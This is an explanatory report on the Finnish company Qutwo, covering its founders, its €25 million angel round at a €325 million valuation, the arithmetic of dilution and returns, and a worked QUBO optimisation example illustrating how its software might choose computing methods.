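# Qutwo's €25 million angel round and €325 million valuation

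## What is Qutwo, and who founded it?

Qutwo is a Helsinki company that sells AI and optimisation software to large firms and prepares them for quantum computers. In May 2026, three months after its public launch, it raised €25 million from individual investors at a €325 million valuation.

Qutwo makes Qutwo OS, a software platform that sends each computing task to the hardware and method that suit it best, which for now mostly means ordinary chips. It does not build quantum computers. The new shares went to angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies in return for a stake. Companies seeking this much money more often turn to a venture capital fund, whose professional managers invest money pooled from institutions and wealthy people. Those managers commonly want a board seat or a veto over big decisions.

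*Peter Sarlin's Qutwo hits $380m valuation in an angel round* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes the high price individuals paid for such a new company to its founder. It describes the deal as the pricing of a "founder-led second act", the first act being a company called Silo AI.

### Silo AI and its sale to AMD

Peter Sarlin, born in Turku in 1986, studied economics before moving into AI. He took two economics degrees at Åbo Akademi University and then a doctorate in information systems, specialising in machine learning, according to *Prof Dr Peter Sarlin* (2026), a curriculum vitae that Zalando, an online fashion retailer and Qutwo customer, published for its annual general meeting. He was a professor of economics at Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki from 2014 to 2022 and has been a professor of practice at Aalto University since 2022. He has also worked at the European Central Bank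 and the International Monetary Fund.

Sarlin co-founded Silo AI in 2017 with five others. According to Silo AI, the initiative came from one of them, Juha Hulkko, founder of the technology company Elektrobit, who feared that Finland and the rest of Europe were losing the AI race. The others were Tero Ojanperä, a former chief technology officer of Nokia; Johan Kronberg, a former chairman of PwC Finland; the entrepreneur Ville Hulkko; and Kaj-Mikael Björk, an academic who would later co-found Qutwo. Ojanperä was the first chief executive, as Silo AI announced in *TRANSFORMING BUSINESS WITH ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, and Sarlin took the job later. Sarlin's curriculum vitae lists his roles together as "Co-founder, CEO and board member 2017-2026".

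Silo AI mainly sold expertise. Large companies came with a product or process they wanted to improve, and Silo AI's engineers built machine learning into it. In a presentation of its history, Silo AI (2023) listed the engineering consultancy Ramboll and the engine maker Rolls-Royce among its first international clients. The company also wanted something it could sell more than once, so it took a loan from Business Finland, the state's innovation funding agency, to develop a platform alongside its project work, according to the agency's *Growth engine company Silo.AI brings artificial intelligence to business use*. Silo AI had 100 employees after three years. It later took outside money from Altor Fund V, a private equity fund, according to Chambers' *Altor and Silo AI partner up*.

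On 10 July 2024 the American chip maker AMD (2024) announced that it would buy Silo AI. By then Silo AI's customers included the insurer Allianz, Philips and Unilever, and one of its business partners put its staff at 300 AI scientists and engineers. The company had trained Poro and Viking, two families of open-source language models for Nordic and other European languages, on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with more than 12,000 AMD processors. This experience with AMD hardware made the team worth more to AMD than to most other buyers, because most AI developers wrote their software for the chips of AMD's larger rival Nvidia.

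AMD paid about $665 million in cash for Silo AI. The Quantum Insider's *After $655 Million Exit, Silo AI Founder Leads Quantum Startup Launch* itself gives $665 million further down. AMD reported the same price both in July and on 12 August 2024, when it completed the purchase, so the $655 million in the headline looks like a slip. Sarlin stayed on to lead the Silo AI team inside AMD.

Silo AI's record gives investors good evidence that Sarlin can persuade large, cautious companies to pay for AI work, and that he can gather a team that a chip maker will pay hundreds of millions for. Both matter to Qutwo, which sells to the same sort of customer. But the sale came seven years after Silo AI's founding, and the company's methods already worked on chips that anyone could buy or rent. The record includes no evidence about quantum computing, and Sarlin needed other people for that.

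### PostScriptum and the February 2026 launch

Qutwo was developed inside PostScriptum, a Helsinki firm that Sarlin founded and chairs. Sources describe the firm in three ways, all of them accurate. Sarlin's curriculum vitae lists it as his family office, a private company that manages the wealth of one person or family. In its recruitment notice, *Executive Assistant*, PostScriptum calls itself a "founder's office" that builds AI companies as well as investing in them. The Quantum Insider calls it a venture builder, a firm that starts companies itself, finds their first staff and pays their first bills, whereas an ordinary investor waits for founders to ask for money.

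Tech.eu's *PostScriptum launches NestAI to build Europe’s next tech frontier* (2025) lists several young AI companies in which PostScriptum owns stakes. Two of the best known are the Swedish companies Lovable, whose software builds apps from written instructions, and Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Legora's Max Junestrand later became one of Qutwo's angel investors. The list also includes QMill, a Finnish developer of algorithms for near-term quantum computers. In July 2026 PostScriptum also invested in SemiQon, which develops and makes components for quantum computers, according to Åbo Underrättelser's *Peter Sarlin investerar i tillväxtbolag som jobbar för statliga VTT* (2026). Sarlin's investments in quantum computing therefore extend beyond Qutwo and include hardware, which Qutwo leaves to other companies.

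Qutwo was built much like NestAI, a laboratory that PostScriptum unveiled in September 2025 to work first on robotics and unmanned vehicles, including for defence. NestAI had hired nearly 50 scientists and engineers before its public announcement, and Qutwo also built up its team before launching. Sarlin dates his role as Qutwo's founder and chairman to 2025, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *PostScriptum Launches Qutwo* reported that the company had more than 30 scientists on launch day and had already signed clients in finance, energy, logistics and online retail. The "three months" between launch and funding round is correct when counted from the first publicity, but it understates the company's age.

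The dates also show that Sarlin founded Qutwo while he still worked for AMD. His post at Silo AI ran into 2026, and Business Finland's *NestAI's develops physical AI for unmanned systems* lists him as both chairman of NestAI and PostScriptum and chief executive of AMD Silo AI.

Qutwo launched publicly in February 2026 through an interview in the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. According to The Quantum Insider's summary, most large companies do not know which of their calculations a quantum computer might speed up, or how switching would affect their existing computer systems. Qutwo proposed to sell them software that simulates the move in advance. The pitch was also political, as the founders want European industry to have its own supplier rather than react to advances made elsewhere. Qutwo's best-known customers so far are Zalando and the Finnish financial group OP Pohjola. OP Pohjola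 set up a joint research unit with Qutwo in July 2026, as O'Dwyer (2026) reported in *OP and Qutwo Debut Quantum Computing Partnership*.

### The other founders, the board and the staff

Sarlin, Björk and Kuan Yen Tan founded Qutwo, according to Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin's AI startup Qutwo hits €325M valuation months after launch*. Björk provides continuity with Silo AI. Tan brings quantum expertise, having co-founded IQM, a Finnish-German company that builds quantum computers.

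The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, which physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Reading the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers like α and β. For 50 qubits, that is about a million billion numbers, more than any normal computer can hold in memory. This growth is why quantum computers are promising and why they are hard to imitate on ordinary chips.

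Tan's experience partly addresses the doubt about Sarlin's record. Having helped build IQM, which makes quantum computers, Tan should have a realistic idea of what the machines can do and how slowly they improve. This does not mean that Qutwo has early or privileged access to IQM's hardware. Qutwo describes its platform as hardware-agnostic, meaning that it does not tie customers to one manufacturer.

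The board includes Pekka Lundmark, a former chief executive of Nokia (Quantum Computing Report, 2026). Nokia's strategy and technology chief called Silo AI "a great long-term partner" when AMD announced the purchase. Lundmark has run the kind of company that Qutwo wants as a customer, which is useful to a young firm trying to get large companies to listen.

Sarlin is Qutwo's executive chairman. He holds the same title at PostScriptum and NestAI, according to *Peter Sarlin*, a speaker profile published by Slush, the Helsinki start-up conference. If investors paid mainly for Sarlin, as The Next Web argued, they backed someone who divides his attention between Qutwo and two other companies.

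Qutwo's team grew from more than 30 scientists and engineers to more than 50 in the three months before its May funding round. Many of the original group came from IQM and Silo AI, and others from universities such as UC Berkeley, University College London and Aalto. In May Qutwo also named Microsoft Research and Cambridge as places its people had come from. Both headcounts are rounded figures from the company, but they suggest growth of around two thirds, which is fast for a firm that hires people with such rare training.

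Qutwo, which also spells its name QuTwo, describes itself as "a European AI lab for the quantum era", and it seems to focus more on AI than on quantum technology. Its careers page lists two technical vacancies, one for an engineer to compress AI models so that they need less memory and computing power, and one for an architect of a system that runs large language models. The rest are sales posts in Helsinki, Stockholm, Munich, Berlin and Paris, plus an open application. So few vacancies are a poor guide to the work of 50 people, and the same page mentions in-house quantum algorithms and simulators, but Qutwo is probably not a physics laboratory.

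### The founding argument

Sarlin explains his case for starting Qutwo by comparing it with the recent history of AI. For decades, most computing ran on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that work through a few streams of instructions very quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images, perform thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which is easy to split into calculations that a GPU can do simultaneously. Moving from CPUs to GPUs let AI developers train far larger models, and companies then spent billions on data centres full of GPUs.

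Sarlin concludes from this that cheaper and faster computation did as much for AI as new ideas did. He also concludes that new hardware is of little use until someone has adapted the software to it, so companies that start adapting early have an advantage. He thinks quantum processors could be the next such shift, and that companies should begin now to find out which parts of their work would move to them. In the Handelsblatt interview he predicted a gradual change, with ordinary and quantum machines working side by side for years, and Qutwo is aiming at the market in that period.

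This is a forecast, and the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks. A GPU does the same arithmetic as a CPU, only much more of it at once, so engineers who moved a neural network from one to the other had to rewrite code but not change the mathematics. A quantum computer needs a different algorithm. Reading n qubits returns only n ordinary bits, however many numbers it takes to describe their state, so the algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the qubits are read. Researchers know how to do that for some problems, such as simulating molecules, but for many others they know of no way that beats an ordinary computer. They don't yet know whether training large AI models belongs to the first group. GPUs were also already cheap and mass-produced when AI researchers adopted them, because video game players had paid for their development. Quantum computers have had no such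 market.

The more modest part of the argument still holds. If only some calculations will ever benefit from quantum computing, a company has more reason to learn which of its own will, and Qutwo can charge for helping with that whatever the answer. But Qutwo's claim has grown. In February, Sarlin told Handelsblatt that quantum computing could be the next big shift in computing power. In May, Quantum Zeitgeist's *Qutwo Secures €25M Angel Round at €325M Valuation* quoted a statement in which the company told customers that "the question isn't whether quantum will reshape AI at scale", only whether they would be ready. The Next Web, however, wrote in its coverage of the same funding round that quantum computing had not arrived.

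## What did investors buy in May 2026, and what does €325 million mean?

The investors bought new shares in Qutwo for €25 million, at a share price that made the whole company worth €325 million on paper. Krogerus, the law firm that advised Qutwo on the deal, gives both figures. Quantum Computing Report converts them to $29.4 million and $382.2 million.

The cash went to Qutwo. *Finnish startup Qutwo raises €25m to bridge AI and quantum computing* (Laoun, 2026) reports that the company will spend it on its platform, more technical staff and getting its optimisation software to early customers faster.

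The investors received a small stake in Qutwo for their €25 million. Young companies rarely pay dividends, so the investors will probably make money only by selling their shares, in a takeover or after a stock market listing.

### Who invested

Laoun names five of the investors:

- Yuri Milner, who made a fortune from early stakes in Facebook and other internet companies
- Xavier Niel, founder of the French telecoms group Iliad
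- Ilkka Paananen, co-founder of the Finnish games company Supercell
- Max Junestrand of Legora
- Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models

Quantum Computing Report also names Niklas Zennström, who co-founded Skype and later the venture capital firm Atomico, and founders of the food delivery company Wolt. Tech.eu mentions "co-founders and owners" from Atomico, Index Ventures (another venture firm), and Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl.

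People connected with Index and Atomico invested in Qutwo, apparently with their own money rather than the firms' funds. The person from Atomico is presumably Zennström. The distinction matters because when a venture firm invests, its partners have normally examined the company and agreed to risk their clients' money on it.

Qutwo's announcement, quoted in *Qutwo* (Chowdhry, 2026), refers to "Midas-listed investors, experienced founders, and industry leaders". The Midas List is Forbes' annual ranking of venture capital investors, so some of the angels are professional start-up investors. Quantum Zeitgeist also lists European family offices among the backers. "Angel round" is therefore a slightly loose description, although family offices, like angels, invest private wealth and have no outside clients.

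Qutwo has not disclosed how much each investor put in, so the list of names does not show whether Milner, for example, supplied half the money or a token amount. The company has also not disclosed which class of shares it sold or what rights came with them, and both affect what the shares are worth.

### Before or after the new cash

A valuation can include the cash a company has just raised (post-money) or leave it out (pre-money). The €325 million is more likely post-money. Krogerus and Tech.eu do not specify, but Laoun and AI World's *Qutwo lands €25M angel round to bridge AI and quantum compute* (2026) both call it post-money. These two reports may share an origin, since AI World published five days after Laoun and lists Qutwo and the company database Crunchbase as its sources.

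On that reading, Qutwo was worth €300 million before the deal, and the new investors own 25/325 of it, or 7.7%. Suppose Qutwo had 10 million shares beforehand (the real number would not change the result). Each share was then worth €30, so Qutwo had to create about 833,000 new ones to raise €25 million. That brings the total to about 10.83 million shares, worth €325 million at €30 each.

No existing shareholder had to give up shares, but each now owns a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. A founder who owned half of the company before the deal would own 46.2% after it. Dilution doesn't make the founder poorer on paper, because the company now also has €25 million in the bank.

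If the €325 million was a pre-money figure, Qutwo was worth €350 million after the deal and the new investors own 25/350 of it, or 7.1%, compared with 25/325, or 7.7%, if it was post-money. This small difference in ownership affects everything the investors might earn later.

| | If €325m is post-money | If €325m is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | €300m | €325m |
| Value after the new cash | €325m | €350m |
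| New investors' share | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Return if Qutwo sells for €565m | 1.74 times | 1.61 times |
| The same, after 20% dilution | 1.39 times | 1.29 times |

Qutwo hasn't published whether its €325 million valuation includes shares set aside for employee stock options. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, and Qutwo offers options to all its staff. Companies often count the shares set aside for options as if they already existed. If a tenth of the shares behind the €325 million were of this kind, they would account for €32.5 million of the valuation, and the existing owners' shares would have been worth €267.5 million before the deal, not €300 million. If Qutwo left these shares out of the count, the new investors' 7.7% will shrink as employees use their options.

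### What a sale would return

Silo AI sold for $665 million, or about €565 million at the exchange rate at the time of Qutwo's funding round. If Qutwo sold for the same amount, the angels' 7.7% would be worth about €43.5 million, or 1.74 times what they paid.

They would probably get less, because Qutwo is likely to sell more shares before then. If it raised €100 million from new investors at a pre-money valuation of €400 million, for example, those investors would own a fifth of the company and everyone else's stake would shrink by a fifth. The angels would then own about 6.2%, worth €34.8 million in the same sale, or 1.39 times what they invested. This dilution could still benefit them if Qutwo needed the extra €100 million to become worth buying.

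Either return would be modest for an investment this risky. Over the seven years that Silo AI took to reach its sale, 1.74 times the money works out to about 8% a year, and 1.39 times to just under 5%. An investor could reasonably hope for something similar from a broad fund of listed shares, with far less risk of losing everything. If Qutwo had an even chance of becoming worthless, an investor would need to double their money in the good case to break even on average, and another sale at Silo AI's price would return less than that.

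Angel investors expect many of their companies to fail, so they look for a few that return ten times the investment or more. A tenfold return on Qutwo would require a sale at €3.25 billion, or about €4.1 billion after 20% dilution. Unless the investors had reasons other than profit, they therefore need Qutwo to become several times more valuable than Silo AI ever was.

These calculations treat all shares as equal, but they may not be. Professional investors often ask for preferred shares, whose owners can take back their original investment before ordinary shareholders receive anything. In the simplest version, the owner chooses between getting that investment back and taking a normal share of the proceeds. If Qutwo sold for €100 million, a 7.7% share would be €7.7 million, so angels with preferred shares would take back their €25 million instead. Taking the investment back is the better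 choice in any sale below €325 million.

The same protection can hurt the angels if later investors have it and the angels don't. Suppose a fund invests the €100 million from the example above, with a right to a refund, and Qutwo then sells for €150 million. The fund takes €100 million, leaving €50 million for the older shareholders. The angels' share of that is about €3.8 million, or 15 cents for each euro they invested.

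Preferred shares also make a valuation harder to interpret. The €325 million is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares. If the new shares came with a refund right and the founders' shares did not, the new shares were worth more, and the calculation overstates the value of the others.

### How €25 million sets a price for the whole company

Investors paid €25 million for a thirteenth of Qutwo. The €325 million valuation assumes that the other twelve thirteenths are worth the same per share. A listed company's value is calculated the same way, from the small fraction of its shares that change hands on any day, but different people take part in the trades.

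On a stock exchange, a shareholder who thinks the price is too high can sell. Traders who own no shares can also bet against the company by borrowing some, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. The price ends up somewhere between what optimists and pessimists think the shares are worth. In a private funding round, pessimists can only stay out, so the price doesn't reflect their opinion.

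The less money a company needs, the more it can rely on the investors who value it most highly. Suppose Qutwo approached 100 wealthy people, each with €2.5 million to invest. Seventy think the company is worth less than €150 million, 20 would accept a valuation of €250 million, and ten would accept €325 million. Qutwo could raise €25 million from those ten and announce a valuation of €325 million, although the other 90 thought that too high. To raise €75 million from the same group, it would have to lower the valuation to €250 million so that the next 20 would invest.

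A rich individual also has little reason to haggle over the valuation. A €1 million cheque bought about 0.31% of Qutwo, and would have bought 0.4% at a valuation of €250 million. The difference might be worth a lot one day, but an angel who wants to get into a popular deal, or to stay on good terms with its founder, may not think it worth negotiating over.

The price is still better evidence of Qutwo's value than an outsider's guess. The investors could ask Sarlin questions that the public can't, several of them have long records of judging technology companies, and they risked their own money. Sarlin also had a reason not to push the price too high, since Qutwo will have to justify a higher one the next time it raises money. But the €325 million valuation is based on what a small group chosen by the company paid for a small number of shares, so Sarlin could not count on selling the whole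 company for that amount.

### Why angels and not a venture capital fund?

Qutwo named no lead investor. A venture round normally has one, a fund that negotiates the price, examines the company's contracts, accounts and technology, and invests the most. Smaller investors then join on the same terms.

The Next Web infers that Sarlin "likely" chose angels to keep more control while still bringing in useful backers. In his published comment on the deal, Sarlin said that the angels provided "more than just capital" and stressed that they had built and backed global companies themselves. This supports the inference about useful backers, but he did not mention control.

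Control is still a plausible motive, since Silo AI also grew for years before it let a private equity fund buy in. A 7.7% stake would have given any investor few votes. Finnish company law requires a tenth of the shares to demand an extraordinary shareholders' meeting, so even all the angels acting together would fall short. A venture fund gets its power from its investment contract, which might let it block a sale of the company or the hiring of a new chief executive. Angels can ask for the same terms, but a group of individuals with no leader is less likely to insist on them. Qutwo's shareholder agreement is private, so outsiders can't check whether these angels did.

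Price is another possible explanation, though The Next Web does not consider it. A fund that leads an early round often wants about a fifth of the company, because it can make only a limited number of investments and needs a large share of the ones that succeed. A fifth for €25 million would have valued Qutwo at €125 million. At a €325 million valuation, a fifth would have cost €65 million. Angels have no such target, so Sarlin may have preferred them partly because they would accept a small stake at a high price, whether or not any fund made an offer.

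A high valuation is itself useful to Qutwo. It gives recruits a figure for what their stock options might be worth and reassures large customers that such a new supplier will survive. The Next Web similarly writes that the deal gave Qutwo a "public price marker" without the usual conditions of venture capital.

Raising money from angels may have meant weaker scrutiny. Partners in a venture fund have to persuade each other before they invest, and later explain any losses to the institutions whose money they manage. Angels can invest their own money without doing either. Some join because they trust the founder or because another famous name has already agreed, so ten investors may represent only two or three independent judgements. Sarlin's family office also owns part of Legora, so Junestrand was backing one of his own company's shareholders. That is common among founders and entirely proper,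 but his investment is weaker evidence about Qutwo than a stranger's would be.

The named investors are well placed to judge Sarlin and the market for business software, but less obviously qualified to judge Qutwo's quantum work. Although Milner trained as a physicist, he and the others made their names in the internet, telecoms, games, AI and investing.

Venture funds also usually reserve money for later rounds in companies they have backed. Other investors take it as a good sign when a fund invests again, and a refusal can scare them off. Angels make no promise of later funding, although Milner and Niel are rich enough to pay for Qutwo's next round on their own.

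How soon Qutwo needs that money depends on its costs. Its 50 or so scientists and engineers would cost €6 million a year at €120,000 each, a rough assumption for specialists in Helsinki, so €25 million would pay them for about four years. With twice the staff it would last about two years. Computing time and salespeople would shorten that further, while income from customers would lengthen it. Qutwo probably has time to grow into its valuation. If it doesn't and has to sell shares for less than the angels paid, new investors will get more of the company for the same money, and the options of employees who joined at the higher price may be worth nothing.

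### Did the investors want a European champion?

Qutwo says that many of its backers had a political motive as well as a financial one. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, a company representative called the investment "a strategic commitment" to developing the next generation of AI in Europe. The idea behind this, usually called technological sovereignty, is that European companies and governments should not have to depend on American or Chinese suppliers for essential technology. The Quantum Insider reported in February that technological sovereignty was critical for Qutwo's founders.

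Whether it was critical for the investors is much less clear. The claim about their motives comes from Qutwo, which was selling them shares, and the coverage of the deal doesn't quote any of them. In his comment to Tech.eu, Sarlin described them as builders of global companies and didn't mention Europe.

Their past behaviour offers some support. Niel was an early backer of the French AI developer Mistral and helped fund Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. Schwarz Group runs a cloud business that it markets as a European alternative to the big American ones, so its owners would benefit commercially from European software that runs on it. But investors also tend to back companies near home because they know the people, and a European investor with no interest in politics might have made the same choices. Milner, whose name comes first in most of the lists, lives in California and made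 his best-known investments in American and Asian companies.

An offer to buy Qutwo would properly test the angels' motive. Silo AI was promoted as Europe's answer in AI, and then an American chip maker bought it. If a similar buyer offered the angels ten times their money for Qutwo, those who wanted a profit would accept, while those who wanted a European champion would have to refuse. Investors who felt strongly about keeping Qutwo European could have asked for a right to block a sale to a buyer from outside Europe. Qutwo has not announced any such right, and with 7.7% of the shares the angels could not stop a sale by their votes alone.

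European governments have put public money into quantum computing companies. Tech.eu's *planqc raises Series B led by Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026) reported in December that the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the EU backs and the Swedish investment firm EQT manages, led a round for planqc, a Munich company that builds quantum computers from individual atoms. Ireland's state investment fund, ISIF, led a $60 million round for the quantum computer maker Equal1 in January, and the EU's European Innovation Council Fund also took part, according to ISIF's *Equal1 raises $60M to accelerate quantum computing using existing semiconductor manufacturing* (2026). No public fund appears among Qutwo's named investors.

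Other European quantum companies have accepted American money. QuantWare, a Dutch maker of quantum processors, raised $178 million in the same week as Qutwo's round. Its investors included Intel's venture arm and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, according to Intel Capital's *QuantWare Raises $178 Million to Build World’s Most Powerful Quantum Processors* (2026).

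### Other funding rounds in 2026

Few of the European quantum companies that raised money in 2026 announced a valuation, so most of the published valuations to compare with Qutwo's come from companies that make other kinds of software. Model ML, which makes AI software for financial firms, raised $250 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in November, in a round led by General Atlantic and QED Investors (Tech.eu, *Model ML hits $1.5B valuation with $250M raise*, 2026). Pigment, a Paris company whose software helps businesses plan their budgets, raised $250 million at a $2.3 billion valuation in October, in a round that included the Scaleup Europe Fund (Stanciuc, *Pigment raises $250M at $2.3B valuation in round led by EQT fund*, 2026). Blackwall, an Estonian company that protects websites from automated attacks, raised $100 million at a $2.2 billion valuation (Tech.eu, *Blackwall hits $2.2B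 valuation with $100M Series C*, 2026).

| Company | Month (2026) | Raised | Valuation | Share sold, if post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qutwo | May | $29m | $382m | 7.7% |
| Blackwall | October | $100m | $2.2bn | 4.5% |
| Pigment | October | $250m | $2.3bn | 10.9% |
| Model ML | November | $250m | $1.5bn | 16.7% |

Qutwo was therefore not alone in selling a small stake at a high valuation, and Blackwall sold an even smaller one. But Blackwall and Pigment were more mature companies that had already raised several rounds, and investors could look at years of sales before agreeing a price. Model ML is closer to Qutwo in age. It was valued at about four times as much, but it had been public for 18 months, compared with three for Qutwo, and had raised $350 million in total. Qutwo is unusual in getting its valuation so early and without a fund leading the round.

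The quantum companies allow a rougher comparison. A post-money valuation is the amount raised divided by the share of the company sold. QuTech (2026), a Dutch quantum research institute whose former researchers founded QuantWare, puts QuantWare's round at €152 million. At Qutwo's valuation of €325 million, that amount would have bought 47% of QuantWare. Investors at that stage seldom take nearly half of a company, so QuantWare was almost certainly worth more than Qutwo. It also needs far more cash, because it is building a factory for quantum processors.

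Equal1, by contrast, was probably valued below Qutwo. It raised $60 million, or about €51 million, which would imply the same valuation as Qutwo's if the investors received 16% of the company. If they received 20%, Equal1 was worth about €255 million. It already had a quantum computer designed for ordinary data centres, while Qutwo makes no hardware. Groove Quantum, another QuTech spin-off, raised €16 million within a few weeks of Qutwo's deal and would have matched Qutwo's valuation only if it sold less than 5% of the company. Investors thus seem to have valued Qutwo above some companies that make quantum hardware, even though software for quantum computers is of limited use until the hardware works.

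Silo AI may be the most awkward comparison. AMD paid the equivalent of about €1.9 million for each of its roughly 300 scientists and engineers. The angels valued Qutwo at up to €6.5 million for each of its 50 or so, more than three times as much. Headcount is a crude measure, and a company that licenses software can earn more per employee than one that mostly sells its engineers' time. But buyers normally pay extra for control, which AMD got by buying all of Silo AI, and no one has announced that the angels got any control of Qutwo.

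## What does Qutwo's software do?

Qutwo OS is meant to help large companies with planning problems, such as how to supply their mills with wood. The high price investors paid per employee is easier to justify if Qutwo can sell the platform as finished software. But in mid-2026 the platform was unfinished, and Qutwo was still advertising for someone to design its core.

### From a business problem to a plan

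Laoun gives the fullest description of how Qutwo OS works but names no source. The software turns a business problem into mathematics, runs it through several methods, compares the results and picks the most efficient solution. The customer gets a schedule, a plan for allocating resources or a simulation of different scenarios.

The Finnish forest company Metsä Group, which has agreed to use Qutwo OS, chose wood procurement as one of its first projects. Metsä has not published its formulas, but a typical mathematical version of the problem would represent each decision as a variable that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. The decisions might include whether to cut a particular stand of trees this month and whether to send the logs to a particular mill. A formula then gives every possible plan a score, such as the value of the wood minus the cost of cutting and transport. Any plan must also obey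 certain rules, such as supplying a mill with the minimum amount of birch it needs and keeping each truck within its load limit.

Writing this down is often the hardest part, because planners know things that no database contains. If nobody mentions that a forest road turns to mud every April, the software may send trucks down it. Qutwo seems to rely on its staff for much of this work. In two job advertisements, *AI Scientist* and *Optimization Scientist/Engineer*, it sought people who can translate business processes or problems into mathematical models. A third, *Product Lead*, mentions engineers who work at customers' sites. This resembles Silo AI's business, which needed more engineers as it gained customers, although Qutwo could reuse parts of a model built for one paper mill at the next.

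The software compares the plans produced by different methods by scoring each with the scoring formula, and keeps the best one. Finding out how much better a plan could be is harder. Some ordinary solvers (programs that search for the best plan) can prove a limit, for instance that no plan is worth more than €1.01 million. A customer with a plan worth €1 million then knows that no computer of any kind could improve on it by more than 1%.

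Simulations are harder to compare. If two simulations give different forecasts of next winter's demand for tissue paper, nobody can tell which is right until the winter is over. Before then, Qutwo could at best run both on past winters and see which came closer to actual demand.

### A small problem worked by hand

Many quantum and quantum-inspired solvers accept problems written as QUBOs (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation problems). Solving one means choosing yes-or-no values that make a certain kind of formula as small as possible. Qutwo probably uses QUBOs, since another of its job advertisements, *Quantum Algorithms Researcher/ Engineer*, lists them under relevant experience. The example below is only an illustration, not Qutwo's own method.

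Suppose a company can carry out exactly two of three projects, a, b and c. They are worth 3, 2 and 2, but a and b overlap, so doing both wastes 2. Because the solver looks for the lowest cost, the values of the projects go in as negative numbers:

−3a − 2b − 2c + 2ab + 4(a + b + c − 2)²

Each letter is 1 if the company chooses that project and 0 if it doesn't. The term 2ab adds a cost of 2 only when a and b are both 1. The last term is a penalty that is zero when the company chooses exactly two projects and positive otherwise. The problem is called "unconstrained" because the solver has no separate list of rules, so the penalty has to make breaking a rule worse than obeying it.

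| Projects chosen | Cost before penalty | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| b and c | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| a and b | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| a, b and c | −5 | 4 | −1 |
| a only | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| b only | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| c only | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The company should choose a and c. If it looked only at the value of each project, it would rate a and b just as highly, because both pairs add up to 5 before accounting for overlap.

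A solver would receive the formula with the brackets multiplied out. Since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, a² can be replaced by a, and the formula simplifies to −15a − 14b − 14c + 10ab + 8ac + 8bc + 16. It is quadratic because no term multiplies more than two letters together. The 16 is the same for every choice, so the solver can ignore it.

Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too small, the solver may break the rule. For example, if project b were worth 4 and the penalty were multiplied by 0.5 instead of 4, the formula would give −6.5 for all three projects together and −6 for the best permitted pair, b and c. The solver looks for the lowest value, so it would choose all three. A very large penalty can hide the small differences between good plans on some quantum processors, because they can set the numbers in the formula only with limited precision.

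Eight combinations are easy to check, but each extra project doubles the number. With 60 projects, a computer checking a billion combinations a second would need about 36 years. Good solvers avoid most of that work by ruling out large groups of combinations at once.

Turning a problem into a QUBO can also make it bigger. If the company could choose at most two projects instead of exactly two, the usual approach would add two yes-or-no variables to represent unused places. The problem would have five variables instead of three, while many ordinary solvers can handle "at most two" directly. A fair comparison should therefore give an ordinary solver the original problem. If Qutwo gave every method the QUBO version, a quantum or quantum-inspired method could perform better partly because the translation had slowed down the ordinary solver.

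### How the software could choose a computer

Reporters disagree slightly about how Qutwo OS chooses a method. In Laoun's account, it runs several and compares the results. According to AI World, it sends each task to the most efficient option, which may be a cluster of GPUs, a quantum-inspired solver or an early quantum computer. The Next Web similarly describes software "meant to classify, route, and optimise workloads". Running every method costs more than picking one in advance, but to pick one, the software has to predict which will do best.

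Such a prediction needs estimates of how good each method's answer will be, how long it will take and what it will cost. Suppose a delivery company spends €10,000 a day on its routes. An ordinary solver on the company's own servers plans them for almost nothing. A method that runs on rented GPUs costs €40 each time, and the routing software predicts that it will find a plan 2% cheaper. That would save €200, or €160 after paying for the GPUs. If the real improvement is 0.3%, the company saves €30 on its routes and ends up €10 worse off.

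Small losses like this can cancel out the benefit of good choices. If the GPU method saves 2% on ten days out of every 100 and nothing on the other 90, software that always chose correctly would gain the company €1,600 over 100 days. If the software also picked the GPU method on 40 of the other 90 days, it would spend the whole €1,600 on useless runs.

Time matters too, because a route plan is useless once the trucks have left. Companies usually rent quantum computers over the internet and share them with other users, so the time estimate has to include any wait in a queue as well as the calculation.

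Moving data can take longer than either. Sending 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than an hour, which outweighs the benefit of a machine that finishes 20 minutes sooner. The finished formula is usually far smaller than the data behind it. A QUBO with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions contains at most 500,500 numbers, which take up a few megabytes, so it would make sense to prepare the problem close to the customer's data and send only the formula elsewhere.

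Qoro documents similar software for data centres that include quantum computers. That software also splits up problems that are too big for one machine and combines the results, which can make the answer worse. For example, if two delivery regions share trucks, the best plan for each region may use the same truck at the same time.

If a company solves a similar problem every day, Qutwo could run all the methods on last year's problems, record which worked best and use the results to choose a method for new ones. A company with a one-off problem has no such record, so running several methods may be the only way to find out which works best. If the same ordinary solver is best almost every time, the customer can buy that solver and do without the routing.

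### How much has Qutwo documented?

Qutwo confirms the general outline of these reports but not the details. Its careers page describes a platform for optimisation, simulation and machine learning that works with ordinary, quantum-inspired or quantum computing. The platform takes in the customer's data, runs quantum circuits (sequences of operations on qubits), connects to GPUs and supercomputers, processes the results and monitors the system. The page does not explain how the software picks a method or whether it tries several first. AI World's account of the routing may come from Qutwo, which was one of its sources.

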